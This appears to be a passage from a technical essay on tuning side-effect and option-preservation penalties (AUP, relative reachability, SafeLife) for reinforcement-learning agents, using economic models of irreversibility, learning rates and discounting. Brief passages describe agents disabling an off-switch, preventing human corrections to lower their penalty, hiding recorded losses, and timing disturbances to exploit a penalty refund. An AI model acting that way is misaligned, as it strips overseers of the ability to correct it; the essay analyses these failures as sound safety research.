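Suppose a survey then raises the agent's belief to 85%, and no more evidence will come before the conclusive news. Starting is now worth 140 and waiting 113, so the agent should start. The right charge has fallen to 20, because starting now lowers average attainable value by 30 instead of 80. But an agent that still faces a charge of 53 expects to earn only 47 before the news, so it keeps waiting. The outdated charge reduces the project's value to the agent by 19% (own calculation).

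A constant charge of 33 could have worked here. That is the right charge at a belief of 75%, where starting and waiting are equally good. The agent would then start whenever it was more than 75% sure, which is the best rule (own calculation). For a yes-or-no question with a steady chance of news, the designer's mistake is to calculate the charge from the agent's first belief. A constant is harder to defend when the question is how much the owner values something, because the agent should then require a smaller margin as readings accumulate.

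The penalty in Ma and colleagues' experiment shrinks in this way. After an agent has tried an action 100 times, the term κ/√n is a tenth of what it was after the first try. But the penalty also shrank in the versions with a fixed κ above zero, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the shrinking helped.

Training schedules for option-preservation penalties have instead increased them over time. Turner and colleagues raised λ a hundredfold while training their agent in SafeLife, and Wainwright and Eckersley slowly increased their penalties to the maximum. Such a schedule lets the agent learn its task first, which is an optimisation concern unrelated to what the agent knows about people's wishes. A designer could therefore raise λ during training and still want the penalty to fall after deployment, as the agent learns more about its owner.

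Even within training, whether the penalty should strengthen or weaken over time depends on the problem it addresses. *An Information-Theoretic Optimality Principle for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends a strong penalty early and a weaker one later, because its penalty addresses agents' tendency to overestimate the value of their actions, which is worst at the start of training. The paper proposes setting the penalty's strength based on the current size of the agent's prediction errors.

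A constant coefficient doesn't keep behaviour constant during training either. In a simulated running robot task in *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy*, violations fell quickly at first, then rose again between 100,000 and 500,000 steps as the agent learned to earn more reward.

### The same coefficient for every option

Suppose a household robot is clearing a shelf and finds a folder of this year's receipts and a bunch of keys left by a previous tenant. The owner will be home soon and can say whether the receipts matter, but nobody will ever find out what the keys open. Throwing away either item would lower average attainable value by 10, and keeping either one takes up space worth 3. Assume the task reward already includes what each item is worth on average.

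With γ = 0.99 and a 10% chance per step of hearing about the receipts, the right penalty for throwing them away is 9.1. The right penalty for throwing away the keys is zero, because no news about them will ever come. A single λ would have to be above 0.3 to save the receipts and below 0.3 to let the robot throw out the keys (own calculation), so no constant value works, even if the robot never leaves this home.

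Lindner and colleagues describe λ as a global scale for the penalty, which causes the problem. Even a penalty that varies by action can have this problem. *Learning to Undo* (2025) subtracts λ × (1 − Φ) from the reward, where Φ is an estimate of how reversible the action is. If throwing away the keys and throwing away the receipts are equally irreversible, the robot receives the same penalty for both, even if losing the keys matters more.

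A designer could leave λ alone and change the weights inside the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues write relative reachability and AUP as special cases of one formula, a weighted sum of changes (or only decreases) in many sources of value. They suggest giving more weight to states that people care about and learning the weights from human feedback. The weights could also reflect how soon the agent will learn about each option (own inference). But every auxiliary goal would then need an arrival rate, and it is hard to see what rate a randomly drawn goal should have, since it isn't about receipts or keys.

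### Paying once or at every step

The same λ can produce very different total penalties, depending on how often the penalty applies. If a penalty compares the world with one in which the agent never acted, a robot that breaks a vase is penalized at every later step for as long as the vase would otherwise have stayed whole. With the stepwise baseline, it is penalized only once, which is one reason Turner and colleagues introduced that baseline.

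If the damage is permanent and the task never ends, a penalty of c per step adds up to c/(1 − γ). That is 100 times c at γ = 0.99, so a coefficient that works for a one-time penalty will be far off for a per-step penalty, and vice versa. If the task ends, the total also depends on when the damage happens. In a 20-step episode with γ = 0.996, a robot that breaks the vase at the start incurs a total penalty of 19.3c, while one that waits until five steps remain incurs 5.0c (own calculation). This gives the robot a reason to delay the damage, although the vase ends up just as broken. The future-task reward of Krakovna and colleagues avoids this problem because a permanent loss adds up to the same total however much of the current task is left.

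Applying the penalty at every step also makes the first error worse. Suppose the penalty stops when the agent learns the true objective. If it learns sooner, it is penalized for fewer steps and its total penalty falls, but the correct total rises because waiting has become more worthwhile. The table shows the total penalty per unit of permanent loss at γ = 0.99, with both constants set to be correct at p = 0.01 (own calculation).

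| Chance of news per step, p | Right charge | Constant one-off charge | Constant charge per step, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

At p = 0.1, the one-off penalty is a little over half as large as it should be, and the per-step penalty is less than a tenth as large as it should be. A designer who wants a single λ for many deployments should therefore prefer the one-off penalty.

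Wainwright and Eckersley chose a third scheme for SafeLife. Their agent loses λ of reward when it changes a cell from its starting state and regains λ if it restores the cell. Reward regained n steps later is worth γ^n × λ at the time of the change, so the net penalty is λ(1 − γ^n). A penalty of λ(1 − γ) at each of the n steps would have the same discounted total. At their γ of 0.97, the net penalty for a cell that stays disturbed for 20 steps is 0.46λ (own calculation).

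The refund causes problems if λ changes between the disturbance and the restoration. If λ doubles, an agent that disturbed a cell up to 22 steps earlier can restore it for a net gain (own calculation). The agent therefore has an incentive to disturb patterns just before an increase and restore them just after. Refunding the amount originally charged would prevent this, but the designer would have to record every charge.

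### The case for keeping it constant

A constant λ has no such loophole and is easy to check. An inspector can read a fixed value of 0.5 in a configuration file and rerun the tests used to justify it. If λ varied with the rate of learning, the inspector would also have to evaluate the model that estimates this rate, and the tests would apply only to the values of λ that occurred during testing.

The agent also has less opportunity to influence a constant λ. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* warns that an agent may prevent people from correcting it. If a robot's λ depends on how often people correct it, and the robot can reduce the chance of a correction from 10% to 0.1% per step, the penalty for a permanent loss of 10 falls from 9.1 to 0.9, and a destructive shortcut worth 3 then outweighs its penalty (own calculation). Rules that raise λ after each recorded loss have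 a similar weakness, since an agent that plans far enough ahead would benefit if losses went unrecorded. With a constant λ, neither preventing corrections nor keeping losses off the record would lower the penalty.

How much a company gives up for these advantages depends on how much its deployments differ. In the hedge model, a constant coefficient loses 6% or less if the true learning-to-discount ratio is within a factor of two of the one it was set for. If all the owners check their robots every day or two, a shared λ is probably good enough. It is much harder to justify if some customers check daily and others check once a year. In that case, the company could set a fixed λ for each group in advance. This would correct most of the first error and still give the agent nothing to manipulate, but it would not help the robot with the keys and the receipts.

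No published experiment appears to compare a constant option-preservation penalty with one that follows the rate of learning. Overman and Bayati come closest, with a penalty modelled on AUP whose λ changes during use, but it responds to undesirable outcomes rather than expected learning. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues did not test their rising schedule against a constant λ with the same auxiliary goal. A second version of their agent is listed with a constant λ of 0.001, and it did more damage than the version with the rising schedule on the task used for tuning. But it also had a different auxiliary goal, and its λ was a hundredth of the value the rising schedule reached, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule.

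Varying the coefficient may also achieve little if the agent can learn to avoid an irreversible mistake only by making it. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested agents in worlds with a trap that became increasingly hard to escape. As escape became impossible, every method that had to learn without resets ended up in the trap. These included *Learning to Undo* and a Lagrangian agent, which normally adjusts its penalty coefficient as it learns. Agents reset to the start after each episode continued to learn normally.

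## Whether faster learning always calls for a stronger penalty

In every formula so far, the penalty is larger when the agent learns faster. The weight m/(m + r) on a permanent loss rises with m, and the penalty for digging out the hedge rises with s². This reflects what economists call the irreversibility effect, in which the prospect of learning something before a later decision favours keeping options open now. The effect always holds for some kinds of decision, but for others better information is a reason to commit more.

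### When the choice is all or nothing

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, compares two decision makers who are equally uncertain today, one of whom will get better information before a second decision. Epstein uses David Blackwell's definition of "better", under which one source of information is better than another if every user, whatever their aims, would do at least as well with it.

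If the only choice is to commit completely or not at all, better information can turn a decision to commit into a decision to wait, but never the reverse. Committing today is worth the same however good the information is, because it arrives too late to use. Waiting is worth at least as much with better information, because the decision maker can still act on it. In the factory example, a higher chance of learning the price made waiting more valuable and left the value of building unchanged.

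A. Myrick Freeman nevertheless argued in 1984 that quasi-option value can be negative. Fisher and Hanemann replied that he had confused it with the net benefit of preservation. Suppose that developing land brings in 50 in the first period. In the second period, it brings in 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 80 with probability 0.4. A planner who leaves the land alone and then learns which case applies avoids an expected loss of 0.4 × 80 = 32, which is the quasi-option value. But waiting gives up the 50 from the first period, so the net benefit of preservation is 32 − 50 = −18, and the planner should develop now (own calculation).

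The quasi-option value in this model is the probability of the bad case times the loss in that case, so it is never negative. If the news arrives with probability q, the quasi-option value is 32q. Faster learning therefore raises the correct penalty for developing, up to 32, but developing remains the right decision for every q. A designer who lets λ rise with the learning rate should expect cases like this one, where the agent acts irreversibly even though it could have learned the truth by waiting.

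### When the agent chooses how much to commit

Many decisions are about amounts, and here the proof breaks down because a partial commitment leaves some use for the information. Epstein gives a condition that settles the direction in some of these cases. Let J(x, b) be the best payoff the agent can expect from the second decision if it committed an amount x at first and now holds beliefs b. The slope of J in x is what one more unit of commitment is worth at that point. Better information spreads the agent's possible later beliefs further apart but leaves their average where it was. By Jensen's inequality:

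- if the slope is a convex function of b (curving upward), better information calls for a larger x;
- if it is concave (curving downward), better information calls for a smaller x;
- if it is neither, the answer depends on the particular information.

Epstein's example of farms and highways fits the irreversibility effect. A planner decides how much farmland to pave now and can pave more later, but can't turn a highway back into a farm. Leaving an extra acre unpaved adds value later only if the planner would have regretted paving it. As a function of beliefs, this value is flat at zero and then rises in a straight line, which makes it convex, so better information means leaving more farmland unpaved. Similarly, Graham-Tomasi proves that a more informative experiment never lowers the quasi-option tax on each acre developed.

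Some additional information has no effect even here. If two reports would both lead the planner to pave more, being able to tell them apart later makes no difference to today's decision. The penalty should therefore depend only on how quickly news arrives that could make someone regret the act.

Faster learning can also call for a weaker penalty. Suppose a bakery has to order ovens now and will hire workers next month. With K ovens and L workers, it bakes K^¼ × L^½ loaves. A worker costs 1, an oven costs 0.05 and can't be returned, and a loaf will sell for either 1 or 3 with equal probability. If the bakery expects a price P when it hires, hiring the best number of workers earns it a profit of P²√K/4 before the cost of the ovens. If it doesn't learn the price before hiring, P is 2 and P² is 4. If it does, P² will be 1 or 9, which averages 5. The ovens are then worth a quarter more, and the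 bakery should order 156 of them instead of 100 (own calculation, from the model of a firm in Epstein's paper).

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, deny that such cases are exceptions. The firm can't return the capital, but more capital lets it produce a wider range of outputs, so buying more keeps its options open. If workers can replace capital easily enough, a smaller stock gives the wider range, and better information then calls for less capital. They prove that, for a standard family of production functions, better information always calls for changing the capital stock in the direction that widens the range.

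If they are right, a penalty can push the wrong way because of how it measures lost options. One that counts the ovens as a loss because they can't be returned will do this, and AUP may too, since it also penalises gains in attainable utility. Raising λ because news is coming would then discourage buying ovens when the bakery needs more of them (own inference).

Narain and colleagues accept one important exception, which is using up a stock. Suppose a robot has 100 litres of water to keep a garden alive for three dry weeks. Water saved for the third week has to go into a second tank, which is equally likely to be sound or to lose three quarters of its contents. The robot may or may not find out which before it decides how much to use in the second week. Water used in the first week is gone, so the irreversibility effect implies that the robot should save more if it expects to find out.

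Whether faster learning calls for a stronger penalty depends on how quickly extra water loses its value, which economists measure by relative risk aversion. When it is 1, doubling the amount of water halves the value of one more litre, and when it is 2, doubling the amount cuts that value to a quarter. The table shows how many litres the robot should use in the first week (own calculation, from Epstein's model of saving).

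| Relative risk aversion | Never finds out in time | Finds out before the second week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39.0 | 38.4 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 27.9 | 28.2 |

Faster learning has two opposing effects on how much water the robot should save. Saved water becomes more useful if the robot will have learned where to put it, which favours saving more. But a robot that will divide the remaining water well also needs less of it for the later weeks, which favours using more now. The second effect is larger when relative risk aversion is above 1. The differences in this example are only about 1%, so a designer could ignore them.

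Relative risk aversion in this model also determines how willing the robot is to accept a dry week now for a wet one later. Narain and colleagues ran simulations with preferences that separate the two, and found that learning never reduced saving when the decision maker was willing enough to shift consumption between periods, whatever the degree of risk aversion. They regard the exception, where learning does reduce saving, as a special case. It would not arise for an agent whose reward is simply proportional to the water used, but it could arise for one whose reward has sharply diminishing returns (own inference).

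### Harm that builds up

The same cut-off appears in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000). They study a possibly toxic substance that people consume in two periods. The damage comes in the second period and is proportional to the total consumed so far, minus what has decayed. Between the periods, researchers learn something about how toxic it is.

Here consumption today limits later choices and also adds directly to later damage. For small risks, or when there are only two possible levels of toxicity, better information reduces consumption today only if people's prudence, which measures how strongly they save in response to a future risk, is more than twice their risk aversion. If relative risk aversion is constant, it must be below 1 to meet this condition. Gollier and colleagues note that estimates of relative risk aversion range from 0.1 to 100,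 so the theory gives little guidance on which case applies.

The simulations vary how much the researchers learn, from nothing to a report that shifts even odds by 20 percentage points. At a relative risk aversion of 0.5, the most informative report cuts consumption today from 10 to 4 if people can later remove the substance from the environment, and to less than 2 if they can't. At 1, information has no effect until the inability to remove the substance starts to matter, and then it reduces consumption. At 2, with removal impossible, a little more information reduces consumption when the report shifts the odds by about 7.5 points but increases it when the shift is about 17.5. So as learning gets faster, the correct response can switch from consuming less to consuming more, even if nothing else about the problem changes.

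Narain and colleagues object that the condition on prudence is sufficient but not necessary, so the irreversibility effect may hold even where the condition fails. The last simulation's results are consistent with their objection over part of its range.

Climate policy is the best-known case of harm that builds up. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) added uncertainty, learning and irreversibility to an existing empirical model. They found that, for most parameter values, emission cuts today should be smaller if better information about the damage is coming than if it isn't. Many economists had taken the irreversibility effect to mean that the cuts should be larger. Ulph and Ulph also show that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so those conditions can't settle the question.

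### When both choices close something off

Emission cuts also involve unrecoverable spending. Ha-Duong (1998), in *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices*, weighs this spending against the irreversible build-up of greenhouse gases. Waiting to cut emissions may itself close options, because it gives up the chance of stabilising greenhouse gases at the lowest concentrations.

In the model, the world either cuts emissions early or stays close to business as usual for the first two decades. In 2020 it chooses to hold carbon dioxide at either 450 or 550 parts per million. There is a 10% chance that climate damage is 7.8 times as high as in the other case, and everyone learns which case is true in 2020, whichever path the world has taken. The decision maker is risk-neutral and discounts at 4% a year, and energy systems take about 50 years to adjust. Ha-Duong compares the cost of each path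 when the 2020 decision can use this information with its cost when the decision must rely on the initial expectations.

Without the news, early cuts cost more than late ones by 0.51% of a year's gross world product. With it, the difference falls by about half, to 0.26%. The option value of cutting early is therefore 0.25%, which was roughly 50 billion dollars at the time.

"About half" summarizes ten sets of assumptions, for which the share ranged from 3% to 70%. The option value of early cuts was positive in the six cases where early cuts looked more expensive when future information was ignored, and negative in the four where they looked cheaper. With energy systems that adjust in 20 years instead of 50, for example, early cuts were ahead by 0.56% without future information and by only 0.26% with it. Being able to adapt later makes either first choice less costly if it turns out to be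 wrong. It never changed which first choice was best, although Ha-Duong attributes this to allowing only two choices.

A negative option value here does not contradict Fisher and Hanemann. In their model, development leaves nothing to decide, so information has no value afterward. In the climate model, information is useful on both paths. In the central case, it is worth 2.89% of gross world product after early cuts and 2.64% after late ones. The option value is the difference between these two values, so it can be negative even though neither of them can.

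Measuring a penalty against a baseline of doing nothing amounts to assuming that the agent loses no options by doing nothing. If a robot finds a slow leak under a floor, both lifting the boards and leaving them may destroy something. The correct penalty for lifting them is then the value of the coming information if the robot leaves the floor alone, minus its value if the robot lifts the boards. This difference may be negative (own inference), in which case a positive penalty has the wrong sign and a higher λ can't correct it.

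### When the agent learns only by acting

In all of these models, information arrives whatever the decision maker does. With offshore oil, it may come only from development itself. Freeman and, independently, J. R. Miller and F. Lad raised this possibility. Fisher and Hanemann reply that how much development this justifies depends on how the information is produced. In Freeman's model, any development reveals everything, so the smallest amount is enough. If a larger project reveals more, but with diminishing returns, an intermediate amount may be best. Graham-Tomasi also warns that the theorem about the tax may fail if a larger investment produces more information.

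In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) applies this argument to AI. Society chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b per period and, if AI is harmful, causes damage d, which is greater than b. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this after the first period equals the share of adoption in that period, so society learns nothing without some adoption.

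If society can reverse adoption, it should adopt fully at first whenever the probability of harm is below

(1 + δ)b / (d + δb),

where δ is the discount factor between the periods. Without learning, the limit would be b/d. For b = 1, d = 3 and δ = 0.9, learning raises the limit from 33% to 49%. Even a society that expects AI to do more harm than good should therefore sometimes adopt it, and withdraw it if the harm appears.

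If adoption can't be reversed, the best adoption share in the first period is often between none and all. The table gives this share for the same numbers. The last column assumes instead that full information arrives after the first period even if no one has adopted AI (own calculation from Gans's payoffs).

| Probability of harm | No learning | Learning by adopting, reversible | Learning by adopting, irreversible | News arrives anyway, irreversible |
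|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 59% | 0% |
| 36% | 0% | 100% | 44% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At 30%, the prospect of learning is a reason to adopt less, as the irreversibility effect predicts, but society should stop adopting altogether only if it will learn whether or not it adopts. At 36%, society should adopt nothing if it can't learn and 44% if it can learn by adopting, even though it can't undo the adoption. A penalty that rises with the chance of learning would discourage adoption in this second case, where the chance to learn is a reason to adopt more.

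Gans traces the disagreement with *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) to this assumption. In their model, which favours gradual adoption, society learns about the risks as time passes, however much AI it has adopted. Neither assumption is right for every harm. A laboratory can test whether a chatbot gives dangerous instructions, but the effect of chatbots on employment may show only after many firms start using them.

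### Starting with a trial that can be undone

An agent may be able to get the information without making the full commitment, as with removing one metre of hedge. Suppose a robot could reorganise a workshop, and there is a 60% chance that the owner will like the new order. Nobody could undo a full reorganisation, but the robot could first rearrange one shelf in twenty and put that shelf back if necessary. Reorganising everything gains 100 a month if the owner likes it and loses 100 a month if not. Rearranging one shelf gains or loses 5 a month, and the owner's reaction shows for certain whether they like the new order. The workshop will be in use for two months, and the discount factor is 0.9 a month.

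If the robot reorganises everything now, it can expect 20 this month and 18 in today's value next month, or 38 in total. If it tries one shelf, it can expect 1 this month. Next month it will do the rest only if the owner liked the result, for an expected 0.9 × 0.6 × 100 = 54 in today's value. The table compares these plans with doing nothing in the first month (own calculation).

| First month | Owner reacts only to changes | Owner will say anyway |
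|---|---|---|
| Reorganise everything | 38 | 38 |
| Rearrange one shelf | 55 | 55 |
| Do nothing | 18 | 54 |

The trial is the best option in both columns, but choosing it matters far more in the first. If the robot could also undo the full reorganisation, it should do everything at once, for an expected value of 20 + 54 = 74.

Now suppose the designers expect the owner to speak up within a month, so they set the penalty for reorganising everything at 54 − 18 = 36. The robot plans as if no news will arrive, so it values the full job at 38, the trial followed by the full job at 19, and doing nothing this month at 18. The penalty reduces the full job to 2, as intended. But if the penalty counts every change, moving the single shelf incurs a twentieth of it, or 1.8. This reduces the trial to 17.2, less than the 18 for doing nothing, so the robot does nothing. If the owner reacts only to changes,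 doing nothing will bring no news, and the robot has given up a plan worth 55 for one worth 18.

The designers set a high penalty because they expected fast learning, but the penalty prevented that learning. Halving it wouldn't help, because the full job would then be worth 20 to the robot, more than either alternative. If the penalty applied only to what the robot can't undo, the trial would carry no penalty, and the robot would choose the trial (own calculation).

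*Optimal Learning on Climate Change* makes a similar choice between experiments. Either raising or cutting emissions would help show whether people are causing global warming, but an increase is irreversible, so a cut is the better experiment even for sceptics. For AI, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends small-scale experiments that reveal harms while people can still limit the damage.

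Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that a tax on expected harm can't produce the best outcome when developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what they believe. In their solution, the regulator first decides whether an algorithm can go straight to the public or needs a limited trial, then uses the trial's results to release or withdraw it. An option-preservation penalty works like such a tax, so designers who can't tell how confident an agent is may do better to require a trial than to search for the right λ (own inference).

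### What to check before tying λ to the learning rate

A designer most needs to know whether information would still arrive if the agent did nothing. It would if the owner reviews the house every evening, but not if the owner only reacts to changes. The designer can't tell these cases apart by counting past corrections, because a busy robot attracts corrections both from routine reviews and from reactions to changes. The designer would have to look at what prompted each correction.

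The designer also needs to know what the agent can still do after each choice, including the choice to wait. If waiting preserves every option and the act is all or nothing, λ can safely rise with the learning rate, provided the penalty measures the loss correctly. If the agent chooses an amount, the designer needs to know whether a larger commitment narrows later choices, as paving farmland does, or widens them, as buying ovens does. If the agent is using up a stock or adding to a harm, the direction in which λ should move may depend on how sharply returns diminish. A designer who doesn't know how sharply they diminish has no good reason to prefer a rising λ to a constant one.

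## Which discount rate belongs in the penalty

The weight on a permanent loss, m/(m + r), depends on the discount rate r as much as on the information arrival rate m, so setting r ten times too high causes the same error as setting m ten times too low. Reinforcement learning agents already have a discount factor, γ, but it may be a poor source for r because researchers usually choose it for reasons that have little to do with how much an agent's owner cares about next year.

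### Four uses of γ

In these methods, γ can express the owner's time preference, meaning how much less the owner values a reward because it comes later. It can also stand for the chance that the task continues for another step. A low γ makes training easier because the agent only has to predict the near future. γ also sets the horizon over which a penalty measures what the agent can still achieve.

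One value rarely suits all four. Suppose a robot takes one step per second. At γ = 0.996, a reward loses half its weight in 173 steps, or just under three minutes (own calculation). That may be a sensible horizon for clearing a table, but hardly anyone cares only half as much about a vase that breaks in three minutes as about one that breaks now.

AUP uses a single γ for the task reward and every auxiliary goal. Relative reachability has a separate discount factor for reachability, g, and Krakovna and colleagues tested it at 0.99 and 1. At g = 1, the penalty doesn't depend on how long it takes to reach a state, so it applies only to irreversible losses. At g = 0.99, it also applies when the agent makes a state slower to reach.

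This difference determined the result of their test with the vase on the conveyor belt when the penalty's baseline was a world where the agent never acted. At g = 0.99, the agent put the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. At g = 1, with a penalty on losses only, it left the vase safe. Lifting the vase was reversible and so incurred no penalty, which meant the agent gained nothing by undoing it. Relative reachability failed a version of this test when Turner and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.996, and they note that it passes without discounting.

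Krakovna and colleagues still used the agent's own γ to weigh delayed damage. With the stepwise baseline, their penalty simulates what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on and discounts later differences, so damage that appears d steps after the action has weight γ^d. For a vase that breaks after 100 steps, the weight is 0.37 at γ = 0.99 but only 0.006 at γ = 0.95 (own calculation). Lowering γ to speed up training would almost eliminate the penalty for slow damage.

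The future-task reward uses γ for three things: the chance that the current task continues, the discount on the distance to a future goal, and the learning algorithm's discount factor. In the tests by Krakovna and colleagues, a goal 20 steps away was worth 0.82 to the exact agents (γ = 0.99) and 0.36 to the neural-network agents (γ = 0.95), although the imagined owner was the same (own calculation).

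Separating these uses reveals an assumption about the owner. Let q be the chance that the current task continues and d the owner's discount factor, so that the agent plans with dq. If an act permanently lowers the average value of future tasks by L, the total loss of extra reward is

β × L × (1 − q) / (1 − dq).

At d = 1 this equals βL, the figure from Krakovna and colleagues' formula. Their formula therefore describes an owner with no time preference, for whom only the end of the task matters. With q = 0.99 and d = 0.99, the loss is about half as large (own calculation).

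The delayed specification game uses two discount factors, γ after the correction and the derived factor γ(1 − p) before it, where p is the probability of correction at each step. Turner reports being surprised that the derived factor was strictly lower than γ. If a correction comes after ten steps on average, p is 0.1, and an agent with γ = 0.996 should plan with 0.896 until the correction (own calculation). The AUP agent tested with a correction at step 10 used 0.996 throughout.

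### What happened when researchers varied γ in AUP

Turner and colleagues trained AUP agents in their five grid worlds at a range of γ values. A low γ heavily penalized ordinary movement, because the auxiliary values depended mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings. In the crate world, a γ of about 0.996 worked best. Performance fell as γ came closer to 1, because the agent needed more experience to learn the auxiliary values.

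An example with a single auxiliary goal shows why the penalty for movement becomes large. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends on a certain square. From n steps away, the agent can collect at most γ^n/(1 − γ). Moving one step farther away reduces this maximum by a fraction 1 − γ, whatever n is. The table gives the AUP penalty at the default λ of 0.67, ignoring discounting between the steps of the walk (own calculation).

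| γ | Penalty for one step away | Penalty for ten steps away | Penalty for destroying the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 3.35 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| 0.996 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

At γ = 0.9, the penalty for walking ten steps away from the goal is as large as the penalty for permanently destroying it, while at γ = 0.996 the penalty for walking is a twenty-fifth as large. The experiment's random auxiliary goals gave some reward on every square, so the actual penalties for walking would have been smaller.

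In their SafeLife paper, Turner and colleagues prove a general version. If an agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, the value of any auxiliary goal that pays between 0 and 1 per step differs between them by at most

(1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ).

With the γ of 0.97 used in the SafeLife experiments, a move the agent can undo in five steps changes an auxiliary value by at most 4.7, while an irreversible move can change it by up to 33 (own calculation).

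A high γ worsens another failure, in which the trial-and-error agent disabled its off-switch. Turner and colleagues explain that the penalty compares disabling the switch now with doing nothing for one step, after which the agent could still disable it. In their worked example, the two options differ by only one step's reward out of a total of γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.996 that is 1 out of 249, so the penalty is 0.003 against a goal reward of 1 (own calculation). Looking nine steps ahead avoids this, because an agent that had done nothing would already be off by then.

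The best γ in this experiment reflects how much the agent could learn in 6,000 episodes of at most 20 steps each. It is very weak evidence about time preference, since at γ = 0.996 a reward at the end of a 20-step episode still has 92% of its initial weight (own calculation). The experiment also changed γ for the task and the auxiliary goals together, so we can't tell which of the two needed 0.996.

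### What the scaling in AUP removes

Auxiliary values grow as γ approaches 1. A goal that gives a reward of 1 per step forever is worth 10 at γ = 0.9 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. Without a correction, the penalty for losing it would grow a hundredfold. The division in the grid-world version of AUP prevents this, so destroying one of three equally valuable goals gives a ratio of one third at any γ.

The correct weight on the loss still depends on γ, because a patient owner cares more about what the agent can do after a late correction. The last column gives this weight for a 1% chance of news per step (own calculation).

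| γ | Value of 1 per step forever | AUP ratio for losing one goal of three | Correct weight on a permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.91 |

The weight rises elevenfold from the top row to the bottom, but the AUP ratio stays the same. A designer who found a good λ at γ = 0.9 and then moved to a more patient owner would therefore have to raise λ elevenfold. If the task gives its reward only once, part of the growth that the division removes was also real, because a permanent loss is larger relative to a single reward when the owner is more patient. λ would then have to rise about 1,100-fold (own calculation).

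The SafeLife version of AUP has no such division, so raising γ from 0.97 to 0.99 at the same λ would triple the penalty for a permanent loss (own calculation). *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* multiplies the task reward by 1 − γ because the episode continues after the agent reaches its goal, which lets the agent collect the goal reward many times. Changing γ from 0.996 to 0.99 would make this reward 2.5 times as large and so weaken the penalty relative to it (own calculation).

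### Patience can favour waiting or acting

For the irreversible project that has a 60% chance of yielding 10 a year and otherwise loses 10 a year, a more patient agent should be more careful with its options. If news takes 100 years on average (m = 0.01) and the discount rate is 5%, starting is worth 40 and waiting 20, so the agent should start. At a discount rate of 1%, starting is worth 200 and waiting 300, so it should wait. The correct charge for starting rises from 13 to 200 (own calculation).

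The factory from the first section gives the opposite result. The firm should wait at an interest rate of 10%, but at 5%, a factory built next year at the low price would cost 1,524 and earn 2,000 in today's money. Building is profitable at either price, so learning the price can't change the decision and is worth nothing. The table repeats this for other rates (own calculation).

| Interest rate | Build now | Wait a year, then decide | What the news adds | Best choice |
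|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,600 | 2,476 | 0 | Build |
| 7% | 1,457 | 1,395 | 33 | Build |
| 10% | 600 | 773 | 227 | Wait |
| 15% | −67 | 304 | 304 | Wait |
| 20% | −400 | 83 | 83 | Wait |
| 25% | −600 | 0 | 0 | Never build |

As the discount rate increases, the quasi-option value rises, peaks at a rate near 14%, and then falls. At the peak, if the firm learned nothing, it would be indifferent between building next year and never building.

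The two examples differ because the factory requires 1,600 at the start and the project requires nothing. A lower rate favours acting by making later income worth more compared with an initial cost, but it also favours waiting by making a year's delay less costly. *Interest Rates, Irreversibility, and Backward-Bending Investment* (Chetty, 2007) studies firms that face both effects. When rates are low, an increase raises investment because it makes delay more costly. At higher rates, the cost of capital dominates and a further increase lowers investment. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2004) also argue that very low rates discourage investment, because the profits a firm forgoes while it waits then matter little compared with what it gains by waiting. They report evidence that the relation between rates and investment changes direction.

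Both effects appear if the project costs 10 to start. At a discount rate of 1%, waiting is worth 297 and starting is worth 190. At 5%, waiting is worth 19 and starting is worth 30. At 20%, waiting is worth 1.1 and starting is worth 0. The agent should therefore wait at 1%, start at 5% and wait at 20% (own calculation).

Option-preservation penalties are meant to prevent damage that usually brings an immediate gain and a lasting loss, as when a robot saves two seconds by breaking a vase that its owner would have kept for decades. In such cases, greater patience calls for a larger penalty. If the harm comes first and the benefits endure, as when a robot digs up a lawn to repair a drain, greater patience may call for a smaller penalty (own inference).

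### When the discount rate changes with distance

An agent with a constant γ is time-consistent, meaning it has no reason to abandon a plan merely because time has passed. People often discount differently. In quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a reward t years away has a weight of φδ^t, where φ is below 1 and applies to everything except the present. With φ = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, someone prefers 110 in eleven years to 100 in ten. After ten years, the 110 is still a year away and worth only 73, so the same person takes the 100 (own calculation).

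Grenadier and Wang (2007), in *Investment under uncertainty and time-inconsistent preferences*, study entrepreneurs who discount this way. The effect on when they invest depends on whether the payoff comes all at once or over time, and on whether they foresee their own inconsistency. For example, an owner could sell a plot of land for 100 today, or wait for news and sell for an expected 120 next year. A time-consistent owner would wait, since 120 × 0.95 = 114. With φ = 0.7, waiting is worth only 0.7 × 114 ≈ 80, so the owner sells today.

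The factory pays over time, and in this case the same φ causes delay. At an interest rate of 5%, a time-consistent owner builds now. An owner with φ = 0.7 values building now at 1,400 and building next year at 1,733, because φ reduces the weight on next year's cost but not on today's, so this owner postpones. A year later, waiting again looks better even if the price has risen, and an owner who doesn't foresee this never builds. An owner who foresees endless delay should build at once, because building now is worth 1,400 and never building is worth nothing (own calculation).

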